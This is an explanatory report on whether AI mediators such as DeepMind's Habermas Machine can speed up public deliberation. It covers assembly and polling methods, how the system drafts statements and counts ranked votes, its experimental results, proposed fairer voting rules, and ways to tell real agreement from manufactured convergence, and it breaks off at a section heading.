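# Can AI mediation speed up collective deliberation about transformative technology?

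## Deliberation, mediators and the problem of pace

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and hear reasons, and may change their minds, before making a collective choice. AI mediation places an artificial intelligence system between the participants. Most current mediators run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. They can draft a statement for a divided group to accept or criticise, chair a discussion, condense thousands of written submissions, and argue in place of someone absent.

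People are interested in AI mediators partly because public deliberation is slow and some technologies develop quickly, above all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time). If AI could reduce the time between raising a public question and reaching a binding decision, citizens might be able to influence the decision before it is made. Whether it can depends on what deliberation consists of, which parts of it are slow, and what people mean when they report that a group has agreed.

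### Assemblies and polls

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes deliberation as weighing evidence and many perspectives in search of common ground. It distinguishes this from debate, in which people try to win, from bargaining, in which they give up one thing to get another, and from dialogue, which aims at mutual understanding and need not end in a decision. It also distinguishes deliberation from town-hall meetings and online platforms, where people often just state opinions without first having to learn anything or listen to anyone. These distinctions matter for judging AI tools, because a system that finds wording both sides will sign may have helped them reach a good bargain without deliberating.

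A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected residents who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers usually select members by a two-stage lottery. They invite people picked at random, often 10,000 to 30,000 according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, then draw again among those who volunteer so that the final group resembles the wider population. The members aim for what the OECD calls "rough consensus", a proposal that a large share of them can at least live with. They vote along the way, or when they can't reach consensus. The database behind the OECD's *Innovative public participation* holds 733 assemblies, juries, panels and similar processes from 1979 to 2023, across 34 countries. Germany launched or completed 58 citizens' assemblies in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026).

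In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019), James Fishkin of Stanford University describes the deliberative poll, a method he developed that does not require participants to reach a consensus. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give its members briefing materials that an advisory committee with opposing views has checked for balance. The members talk in small groups under trained moderators, who must not hint at their own opinions, and question experts with competing views. At the end they answer the survey again. Where possible, a control group that did not deliberate answers the same survey, so that researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of other news.

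In eight such polls in Texas, beginning in 1996, the share of people willing to pay a little more on their monthly bills for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. Since 2017, Mongolian law has required parliament to convene a deliberating sample of voters before it can consider a constitutional amendment. When nearly 700 Mongolians met under that law, support for a second chamber of parliament fell from 61 to 30 percent. Fishkin does not consider opinion change a success in itself, but he concedes that if it were rare, there would be little reason to pay for more than an ordinary poll.

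A machine that drafts common statements fits an assembly much more naturally than a deliberative poll, because an assembly produces a text rather than a set of numbers. The moderator in a deliberative poll mostly manages the conversation and makes sure everyone can speak.

### What mediators and facilitators do

The United Nations (2012) defines mediation as a process in which a third party helps two or more parties, with their consent, to prevent, manage or resolve a conflict. The mediator works on the substance of the conflict and may propose terms. According to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, facilitators keep time, share out speaking turns, follow the argument and help the group look for common ground, but they do not supply content or direct the outcome. A facilitator can handle only a few people at once. The usual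 advice for deliberative processes is to split participants into groups of six to eight, so an assembly of a hundred needs between 13 and 17 tables, each with a competent facilitator.

In this report, an AI mediator takes in participants' written views and drafts a statement for the group to accept or criticise. An AI facilitator takes part in live discussion by asking questions, recapping or managing turns. The distinction matters because whoever drafts the text influences what the group agrees to, while a facilitator mostly affects who speaks and when. In practice, the terms are used loosely. The OECD, for example, classifies the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups to vote on, as facilitation.

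Mediators often work in caucus, which Moore (1987), in *Caucus*, describes as a confidential, private meeting between the mediator and an individual party. The best-known case is Camp David, where US President Jimmy Carter brought together Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin in September 1978. Within days, Sadat and Begin were no longer on speaking terms. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site with documents from the US National Archives, Carter became the go-between and revised proposals with each leader in turn, over several rounds, until both signed on the twelfth day. This method is called the single negotiating text. The mediator keeps one draft, collects objections to it from each side and rewrites it until the sides accept it. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, traces the method to the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher.

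Today's AI mediators use that design almost unchanged. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a protocol in which participants write to the system and never speak to each other. This privacy makes people more candid, since other participants can't disapprove of them. It also removes most of what builds trust and empathy between opponents, and Tessler and colleagues leave open whether a proposal can last without that trust and empathy.

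Human mediators have argued for decades about caucusing, or meeting with each party separately. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Shuttle Diplomacy in Mediation* reports that critics think it gives the mediator too much influence and makes the parties dependent, whereas joint sessions keep things in the open. Defenders answer that in some disputes people will not speak frankly in front of each other, so private meetings may be the only way forward. Both points apply to AI mediators, but the worry about influence is greater. Sadat and Begin had delegations to scrutinise each draft. A member of the public who sees only the system's summary of others' views cannot check it unless the organisers publish the original submissions.

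### Fishkin's trilemma

Even if small groups with good facilitators deliberate well, a government that might want more of them faces an obstacle described by Fishkin's trilemma. Democracies aim for broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality (everyone's view counting the same). Familiar institutions can deliver any two of these but tend to lose the third.

South Korea's decision on whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin Gori 5 and 6, shows how hard it is to combine equality, deliberation and mass participation. A referendum would have let every adult vote and counted every vote equally, but few voters would have had much reason to study reactor economics for the sake of one ballot among millions. Open public meetings would have produced real discussion, but the people who turn up tend to be those with the most time, money or anger. The government instead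 handed the decision to a national deliberative poll. Nearly 500 people deliberated for several days and came out 59.5 to 40.5 percent in favour of finishing the reactors, as Fishkin recounts. The process was equal and deliberative, but tens of millions of other Koreans took no part in it.

AI bears on the trilemma because much of the difficulty of adding people is the extra work for organisers. A human mediator can digest five opinions, but Tessler and colleagues consider a thousand impossible. Software has no such limit in principle. But participants' attention is scarce too, and a faster mediator doesn't give them more of it. Someone who has not spent the hours learning about reactors has not deliberated about them, even if a system processed their first reaction efficiently.

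### The stages, and where AI can enter

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* draws a set of good-practice principles from close to 300 cases. Arranged in order of time, they give the stages of a public deliberation:

1. **Framing the question.** A public authority sets the task as a clear question tied to a public problem.
2. **Recruiting.** Organisers hold the lottery, and pay participants or cover costs such as childcare so that busy and poorer people can come.
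3. **Learning.** Participants get accurate evidence from a wide range of sources and can ask for more.
4. **Discussing.** They weigh the options together, with skilled facilitation and a chance for everyone to speak.
5. **Writing up.** They turn what they have concluded into recommendations.
6. **Official response.** The authority, which should have committed itself publicly in advance, answers the recommendations or acts on them, and reports on progress.

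The OECD recommends at least four full days of in-person meetings, which cover only learning, discussing and writing up. Organisers and governments set the schedule for the other stages.

AI can play four roles in this sequence. An AI mediator can write group statements, which affects both the discussion and the write-up. An AI facilitator can run the live discussion. A summarising system can condense mass public input, and a government may use the summary to frame the question or to inform the people deliberating on it. The French national consultation of 2019, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million online submissions, more than any team of officials could read closely. An AI delegate, an agent that deliberates on behalf of a particular person, can stand in for people who would otherwise have to be recruited, briefed and seated.

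The OECD sorted 50 real cases from 22 countries into nine types of AI use, including translation, transcription, facilitation and "sense-making", its term for analysing large amounts of text. In none of the nine does AI stand in for people as a delegate, and the OECD sees AI as support for participants, never as their replacement.

It also concludes that AI cannot repair the weak link between public participation and decisions. The weakness is in the official response, because a minister who never wanted a good recommendation can delay acting on it indefinitely. The public seems aware of this, since fewer than one in three people in the OECD's 2023 survey on trust thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation.

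### Three meanings of agreement

When an experiment finds that a group "reached agreement", any of three things may have happened.

Participants may have endorsed a common text without changing their views, since endorsement is a rating of how far someone agrees with a group statement. Begin and Sadat signed the same documents, but their signatures don't show that either had changed his mind about Jerusalem. Tessler and colleagues similarly use "common ground" for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which are not necessarily their deep personal beliefs.

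Or participants may have changed their own positions, as the Texans did on renewable energy. If those changes bring people's views closer together, the result is convergence. Detecting it requires comparing each person's views before and after.

Finally, people may regard the process as fair and so accept a decision they still think is wrong. Deliberation scholars call this "meta-consensus". President Moon's government in South Korea generally opposed nuclear power but carried out the poll's verdict anyway. The vote can't show whether the 40.5 percent on the losing side also accepted the decision for this reason.

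A mediator can do well on one of endorsement, convergence and acceptance and badly on the others. Endorsement is the easiest to measure in a short experiment, but it is also the easiest to get without real agreement, since people rarely object to vague wording. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system optimised for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. Convergence is harder to produce through vague wording, but people can converge because a persuasive machine pushed them all the same way. Acceptance matters most to a government that has to enforce a decision, and it is only really tested when the decision starts to cost people money or inconvenience them. A high endorsement score is therefore weak evidence that a divided public would live with the policy.

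### Pace

The reform of kidney allocation in the United States shows both what deliberation can achieve and how long it can take. Critics in the early 2000s argued that the rules for matching donated kidneys to patients might be unfair to the elderly and to some demographic groups. After repeated rounds of consultation, patients, doctors and advocates arrived at a new formula weighing ten factors, which medical practitioners and patient groups praised. According to Tessler and colleagues, the one serious limitation was that the process took 20 years. Patients lived and died under the old rules in the meantime, but the rules could still be changed. That may not be true of a new technology. Once companies have sold it, employers have reorganised around it and investors have sunk money into the plants that run it, it may be impossible to do without it, and a public that finally reaches a view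 can only choose how to adapt. South Korea's citizens faced a milder version of this problem, with two reactors already partly built and much of the money spent.

Slowness can be useful, though, and ancient Athens introduced it deliberately. During the Peloponnesian War, skilled orators had pushed the Athenian Assembly into hasty and disastrous decisions. When the Athenians restored their democracy afterwards, they ruled that a decree of the Assembly could become law only if a panel of citizens chosen by lot heard the arguments for and against and approved it by majority. Fishkin quotes a historian who called this day-long process a "perfectly democratic brake". A tool can save the time people spend waiting for somebody to collate the submissions without reducing deliberation, but if it cuts the time they spend hearing the other side, it cuts the deliberation itself.

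AI mediation would count as speeding up deliberation only if it shortened the time between question and decision without reducing the quality of the result or participants' ownership of it. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* sets a similar standard for human mediators, listing national ownership and the quality of the agreement among its fundamentals, alongside consent and impartiality. In a public deliberation, quality would mean that participants learned something, met the serious arguments on each side and ended with reasons they could state, all of which are among Fishkin's criteria for a good deliberative poll. Ownership would mean that they recognised the result as theirs and could have rejected it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, similarly argues that AI strengthens participation only if it helps governments listen without replacing democratic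 judgment.

Any measure of speed also has to cover the whole process. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine writes its statements in seconds, where human mediators needed several minutes. Saving those minutes matters when a thousand groups are waiting, but they are a very small part of the two decades American kidney patients waited.

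## How an AI mediator writes a statement that a group will endorse

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments with it on 5,734 UK residents, mostly in groups of five. The machine works with participants separately, in caucus, and follows the single-text method that Carter used at Camp David.

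### From private opinions to a group statement

The experiments used yes-or-no questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group covered three questions in about an hour. For each one, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons. The average was 65 words.
2. A language model takes in all the opinions and writes 16 draft statements for the group.
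3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The software treats these predicted rankings as ballots, holds an election and keeps the winner. It then repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rate and rank the winners, and their real rankings decide which statement goes back to the group.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
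7. The system drafts again, this time with the critiques and the first winning statement as well as the original opinions. The members rank the revised statements.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The cycle could continue, but the researchers stopped after one round of critiques.

Each round therefore contains two kinds of election, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026). The first uses predicted votes to choose a winner from each of four sets of 16 drafts. The second uses real votes. Members make the final choice by ranking the four winners, after the system has discarded the other 60 drafts.

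The drafts can also contain ideas that no member proposed. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, describes one group's deliberation on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and suggested that the government invest in non-coercive ways to increase turnout, which nobody in the group had mentioned. A human mediator might well do the same, and new options often settle disputes. But a member who endorses such a proposal may be seeing it for the first time, with no chance to hear arguments for or against it.

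### How the models learned the task

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the predicting model has 1.4 billion. To train them, DeepMind first ran the procedure with 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions in total.

The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model, meaning they trained it further on group statements that participants had rated highly. According to *habermas machine*, they did this in three rounds, each with new participants, and used only statements with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7.

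The predicting model, which the researchers call a personalised reward model, takes the question, one member's written opinion and one draft. It produces a score, *r*, for how much that member is likely to agree with the draft. The researchers trained it on real rankings, which they broke down into pairs: somebody who ranks A above B above C has expressed three preferences. They then fitted a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a member prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

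P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two statements with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen over the other, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring statement's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The model is personalised only through the member's own paragraph and, later, their critique, so someone who writes two vague sentences gets a ballot based on little information. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues compare this to an election in which some voters struggle with a confusing ballot paper. They warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English. One remedy they suggest is to show members their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes, which the version in the experiments did not do.

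The researchers tested versions of the system with parts removed, and the follow-up reports that the simulated election based on these predictions did more than any other component to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. They also replaced the small model that makes the predictions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from Google, which they gave instructions but no extra training. Gemini predicted people's rankings better than chance but always worse than the small model. This is good evidence that data on real people's preferences helped in 2024, but weaker evidence about current models, which are far more capable than either of these.

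### Counting the ballots

The Habermas Machine counts both predicted and real rankings with the Schulze method, a ranked-choice rule that Markus Schulze published in 2011. The researchers wanted a rule with independence of clones because a language model asked for 16 drafts will produce some that are almost identical, and under many voting rules near-copies take votes from each other.

Suppose that five people are discussing the voting age, and the system has written three drafts. L1 proposes lowering the age to 16 and teaching every pupil how elections work. L2 is the same proposal in slightly different words. K proposes keeping the age at 18. The members rank them like this:

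| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | L1 | L2 | K |
| Ben | L1 | L2 | K |
| Carol | L2 | L1 | K |
| Dev | K | L1 | L2 |
| Ewa | K | L2 | L1 |

Without L2, L1 would beat K by three votes to two. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so with L2 on the ballot, L1 and K get two votes each and L2 gets one. K could then win on a coin toss, although three of the five members prefer both L1 and L2 to K. In a group of seven where four people favoured lowering the age and split evenly between the two wordings, K would win outright with three votes.

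The Schulze method instead compares the drafts two at a time. L1 and L2 each beat K by 3 to 2. L1 also beats L2 by 3 to 2, with the votes of Asha, Ben and Dev, so L1 wins. If the system had written only one of L1 and L2, that draft would have won, so the extra copy neither helps nor harms K. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other. Under a rule that is independent of clones, adding or removing copies cannot change whether any other option wins.

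Sometimes no draft beats all the others. A majority may prefer draft X to Y, another majority Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The Schulze method then ranks the drafts by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

Chooi and colleagues think the protection against clones is less useful than it seems, because it covers only exact clones. If Dev still liked L1 but disliked one phrase in L2 enough to rank K between them, the guarantee would no longer apply. They cite other researchers' example of a Schulze election in which near-copies change the outcome. A language model's drafts usually differ a little, so some member will often have a reason to rank another statement between them.

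### The comparison with human mediators

The researchers compared the system's statements with statements written by people. They recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator. They taught the mediators how to write an effective group statement and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred, which could add about half to their base pay. In each round, the other five members saw one statement from the human mediator and one from the AI.

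The members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time, a clear but modest lead. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between groups and questions, the machine's statement had a 57.5 percent chance of being preferred, with a range of 53.5 to 61.4 percent. The machine's statements also received higher ratings for quality and endorsement.

Some of that lead may have come from length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, even though the researchers had adjusted their instructions over several pilot tests to get people to write more. Longer statements tended to do better in the rankings and in both sets of ratings. When the researchers controlled for length, members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. Tessler and colleagues emphasise this result, and it is the most relevant one here because they had trained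 the system to win endorsement. They do not claim that the machine's lead in the rankings, which produced the 56 percent figure, also held after controlling for length.

The researchers also asked 155 people who had not taken part to judge the statements. These outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical than those written by humans. They also thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better and were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The paper's opening summary says outside judges rated the machine higher on "perceived fairness", but the detailed results support this only in the sense that the machine seemed less partisan.

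*habermas machine* stresses that the human mediators came from the same pool as the other participants. They had some instruction and a financial incentive but no experience of the job, so the result does not show that the system outperforms professional mediators. This experiment also left out the critique stage, so the mediators could not take a draft back to the group, hear what was wrong with it and revise it. Such revision was most of Carter's work. The experiment does show that the task is hard enough for an ordinary person to do worse than the machine, even with money at stake. Tessler and colleagues put less weight on beating humans than on the prospect of running many deliberations quickly.

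### What critiques add

In the main experiments, which involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, members could criticise the first winning statement. At the end of each round, they chose between that statement and the revised one. Three separate sets of participants preferred the revised version 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time. The preference held after controlling for length.

Members may have preferred the revised statement only because they had put more work into the question by the time they saw it, and people tend to value things that took them effort. If so, they might have preferred any second version, whether or not it reflected what they had written.

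The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 245 new participants in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as before. They then ranked statements, some from a version of the machine that had received the critiques and some from a version that had not. They saw all the statements at the same point in the session, after the same amount of effort. They still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, again after controlling for length.

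This is among the strongest findings in the paper because it isolates the effect of what people wrote. A system that had only learned to produce agreeable prose would have gained nothing from the critiques. The finding also matters for whether participants see the result as their own, since their objections changed the text in a way the group preferred. The experiment stopped after one round of criticism, so we can't tell from it whether a third or fourth draft would keep improving or would just get longer and more cautious.

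### How much weight the minority gets

A system that aims for high average endorsement could achieve it by writing what the majority thinks. In 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments, group members disagreed about the question at the start. On average, 29 percent of members were in the minority. The researchers wanted to know how much the minority's opinions influenced the statement.

The researchers used text embeddings, which turn a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they embedded a sentence that agreed with the proposal ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one that disagreed. The line between the two embeddings gave them a scale from no to yes on which they could place every opinion and group statement.

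Tessler and colleagues next modelled the position of each group statement as a weighted average of the members' positions, with weights that add up to 1. In the first statements, the minority members' weights totalled 0.29, exactly the minority's proportion of the group. In the revised statements, the total rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision partly meets those objections.

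This change is smaller than it may seem. On a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), if the majority averages 0.8 and the minority averages 0.2, raising the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 moves the statement from about 0.63 to about 0.58. The revised statement is slightly more moderate but still clearly on the majority's side.

The method also has limits, since positions on the scale explained only about 41 percent of the variation in members' own ratings of the question (a correlation of 0.64). The scale also measures a statement's position but not the reasons it contains, so a vague sentence that favours neither side could score near the middle without mentioning anything the minority cares about. The outside raters, who did look at content, thought the machine included the minority's view about as well as the human mediators did. Together, the two results suggest that the system does not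 ignore minorities, but they give little reason to think that it serves them better than a human mediator would.

Representing a minority's views in a text may also help the minority less than it seems to. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three seniors and one junior who disagreed with them. In one condition, an AI system passed the junior's views on to the group as its own messages. The juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied than before, because the seniors discounted the messages as the work of a machine. When the system instead produced its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less isolated. The problem may be milder with the Habermas Machine, which processes everyone's views the same way and gives no one a higher rank. But members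 of real committees and assemblies often differ in status, and the British experiments did not test the effect of such differences.

### Giving minorities a guarantee

Chooi and colleagues object that the minority weights are averages across many groups, so they don't protect the minority in any particular group. The Schulze method can't protect that minority either, because it is majoritarian. If a bare majority prefers one draft to every other, that draft wins, however much the rest of the group hates it.

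In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If most voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins. Independence of clones makes this worse, because the 99 neutral statements count as one option.

They propose choosing only from what the economist Hervé Moulin called the proportional veto core. The idea is that a group of voters should be able to block a share of the options in proportion to its size. Thirty percent of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70 percent of the statements to it. In the example above, one member of a five-person group could block the insult. That member is 20 percent of the group and so needs to prefer more than 80 percent of the statements to the insult, and the 99 neutral ones are enough.

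For five members and 16 drafts, a simple procedure would work. The members take turns in random order, and each strikes out the three remaining drafts they like least. That removes 15 and leaves one, which always belongs to the core. The final draft is never among any member's bottom three.

When a language model can generate an almost endless supply of statements, no one can check them all, so Chooi and colleagues measure how far a statement falls short. They say that a group of voters *T*, out of *n* in total, blocks a statement if its members all prefer some set of alternatives *S* to it, and

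share of all statements in *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε

The allowance ε makes it harder for a group to block a statement. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no group can block it. This is roughly the fraction of voters one would have to disregard to remove every legitimate veto, so zero is ideal.

They tested several voting rules on simulated people. For each of six political topics they gave a language model 100 invented personal profiles, had it write a statement from each person's point of view and then had it rank all 100 statements as each person would. Each voting rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, where the gaps were widest, the average critical ε was:

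| Method | Average critical ε |
|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 |
| A statement picked at random | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |

The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, did best among the familiar rules. Plurality did worse than picking at random. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, did about ten times worse than the veto-based rule, but its score was only around one percent. On these simulated voters, it would therefore rarely have chosen something that a sizeable minority had a right to block. The reason to change it is that bad outcomes, though rare, could do serious damage in a public process, where one statement that insults a minority could discredit the whole exercise.

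Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that voting on finished drafts comes too late, because under any voting rule the language model has already determined which compromises appear on the ballot and which points to emphasise, in ways nobody can see. They call this a new form of agenda control. They propose building fairness into the writing instead. Each member is represented by a separate language model that is given that member's opinion. As the system writes, it estimates how likely each of these models would be to choose a given next word. It explores many possible continuations and searches for the statement that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible.

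Suppose three stand-ins score two drafts, and scores closer to zero are better. Draft P gets −10, −12 and −40. Draft Q gets −20, −22 and −25. P has the better total, −62 against −67, but one member finds it very hard to accept. Blair and Larson's method picks Q because its lowest score, −25, is higher than P's, −40.

In their tests, this produced a better result for the least satisfied stand-in than the Habermas Machine did. According to the 2026 follow-up by Tessler and colleagues, an earlier version of DeepMind's system compared several ways of combining people's preferences, including a similar one that counted only the most dissatisfied member. DeepMind's researchers switched to rankings partly because using scores means comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's, which rewards anyone who exaggerates. In Blair and Larson's method, a single extreme opinion could pull the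 whole text towards it.

Neither alternative has the kind of evidence that supports the original. Blair and Larson measured the probability a language model assigned to a statement, not whether people agreed with it. Chooi and colleagues found the same ordering of voting rules in real ranking data, but the rankings were not of statements written by a mediator. Testing either alternative properly would require giving human groups statements chosen by it and by the original method, then asking the least satisfied members which they could accept.

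In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi and colleagues also prompted language models to write a consensus statement directly, asking for "a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives". The models usually produced statements with a low critical ε, but they did significantly worse than the veto-based method when they had not been tuned to the population in question. A newer model can apparently write a decent compromise without an election, provided it has good information about the people involved.

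### What the design leaves out

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if the members' opinions are ill-informed, the group statement may be too, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot keep people on topic or deal with abuse. The researchers handled the risk of abuse by screening the questions. They had a language model write 10,000 questions from 175 examples, then removed unsuitable ones, including those likely to provoke offensive comments, and kept about 5,500. The results therefore come from a filtered set of questions, although it included contentious topics such as Brexit and immigration.

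The experiments also left out expert evidence. The researchers came closest to a real assembly in April and May 2023, when they ran one online with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises civic lotteries, had selected the participants to match the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and their own positions also moved closer together. But they heard no experts and had no time set aside for learning. The experiment showed that the mediator works with a representative group, but not whether the group would have endorsed the same statements after learning more about the subject.

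In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues propose filling this gap with an AI "expert on tap", which would answer members' questions from a set of balanced sources. That would bring back the learning stage, but whoever chose the sources would gain influence over the result. They also point out that the system depends on people writing what they think. A member who worked out how it responds could overstate their opinion to shift the statement in their favor. Volunteers in a paid study have little reason to do this, but a trade association or a political party might have one.

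Members also never talk to each other, so they miss tone of voice and facial expressions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), regards this as a fault in the whole design. In his view, it treats agreement as the purpose of deliberation, confines politics to a private exchange with a machine, and leaves people only to produce opinions and grade texts. Any arguing, which deliberative democrats consider the purpose of deliberation, happens inside the software. He also objects that an AI system wrote the questions and so helped to set the agenda.

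DeepMind's researchers say that a group statement need not express a single view and can record a "settled disagreement", in which members accept a fair account of where they differ. This answers the complaint about agreement but not the one about people's role, because a member who reads a fair summary of an opponent's argument still can't ask the opponent a question. That may matter little to a committee that needs wording for a report, but two communities that have to live together after a dispute may lose most of what they wanted from the process.

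Rewarding agreement also risks producing bland statements. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, found that people on opposite sides agree more easily on abstract or bland statements than on the specific ones a peace agreement needs. It recommends having AI draft proposals for people to criticise, followed by a final human vote, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does. It also recommends automatically measuring how concrete a statement is, alongside how much people agree with it. The Habermas Machine doesn't measure concreteness. Its training on quality ratings may help, and the outside raters found its statements more informative than the human ones, so blandness was not an obvious problem in groups of five. Blandness might be more of a problem under veto-based rules, because the draft that nobody vetoes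 may be the one that commits the group to the least.

Later projects have divided the work between people and machines differently. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents that represent the participants write the candidate statements and rank them, again with the Schulze method. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), people do the drafting. Michiel Bakker, a co-lead author on the *Science* paper, helped develop the system, which contains interviews with 90 US residents. A user writes a policy on the minimum wage or on hiring foreign workers, and a language model predicts how much each interviewee would support it. The user can then listen to clips of the interviewees explaining their views, revise the policy and see how the predicted support changes.

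In a trial with 44 students, a control group could see how predicted support for a policy changed but could not hear the interviewees explain why. The students who could hear them said they had become better at seeing other perspectives, and their policies acknowledged more points of view. The sample was small, and the first result is self-reported. The predictions of support matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 percent of the time, but that check covered only the two original policies, not the students' redrafts. A student could therefore raise a policy's predicted support without making it any more acceptable to the 90 interviewees.

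## Telling real agreement from manufactured convergence

DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people endorse, so high endorsement mainly shows that the training worked, not that people changed their minds. Participants also rated their own position on every question before and after each session, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On average, their positions moved closer together.

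That could have happened because members read one another's reasons, as the machine presented them, and found some persuasive. Or the system may have manufactured the convergence through its wording, omissions, pressure on dissenters or the score it was maximising. Showing that opinions changed neither proves nor rules out manufactured convergence. The developers of DeliberationBench, a test of how AI systems influence opinions, point out in the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that people who change their views after getting accurate information have benefited. A system rewarded for leaving opinions alone might stop people from changing their minds when they want to.

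### Five checks

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two apart:

1. Researchers can run a control group whose members see each other's opinions without any mediation. If they converge just as much, the mediator added nothing.
2. They can measure whether the statements lean to one side, and whether groups that get more slanted statements move further that way.
3. They can see whether people change places. If everyone shifts one notch in the same direction, a common push is a likely cause. If some former opponents end up keener than some former supporters, individuals have probably reconsidered.
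4. They can ask the same people again weeks later.
5. They can ask people to explain the other side's case, and let the other side judge the explanation.

The Habermas Machine experiments included a control group and two tests for slant, and they offer some indirect evidence on whether participants switched positions. The researchers did not report following up with participants later or testing whether they could explain the opposing view.

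### How far people moved

Tessler and colleagues describe how divided a group is with a group agreement index:

group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |

A unanimous group scores 100 and an evenly split one scores 0. In a group of five with nobody neutral, a 3–2 split scores 60 − 40 = 20, and a 4–1 split scores 80 − 20 = 60.

In the three sets of participants in the main experiments, the index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about eight on average. When one person's switch turns a 3–2 split into 4–1, the index goes up by 40 points, so a rise of eight points is roughly one net switch for every five groups. Five groups contain 25 people. On a typical question, then, about one person in 25 changed sides, after subtracting those who moved the other way. (Somebody who only moves from the smaller side to neutral counts as half a switch.)

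The rise in unanimity largely reflects the same movement as the rise in the average index, though it sounds more impressive. In one set of participants, the proportion of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent, while the average index rose by 8.6 points. If all the extra unanimous groups had started at 4–1, they alone would have accounted for 0.158 × 40 = 6.3 of those points. Much of the convergence may therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the other four. It would be especially useful to know whether those people had heard a good argument or had only learned that they were alone.

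The index also misses changes in strength, such as a move from strong to mild opposition. Participants' own accounts suggest there were many. At the end of a round, they said 30.1 percent of the time that their view had moved closer to the group's, and 60.3 percent of the time that it had not changed. Yet 66.6 percent of the time, they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants reported no change of view but still preferred the group's text to their own. Perhaps the machine had put their opinion better than they had, or they may have adopted a compromise without noticing that it differed from what they first wrote. The survey can't separate these explanations.

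Members who endorsed the final statement more strongly also ended up closer to the positions the others had started with. Tessler and colleagues take this to mean that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But this correlation would also appear if some people are more agreeable, and so both rate statements more highly and give way more easily.

### What the control group rules out

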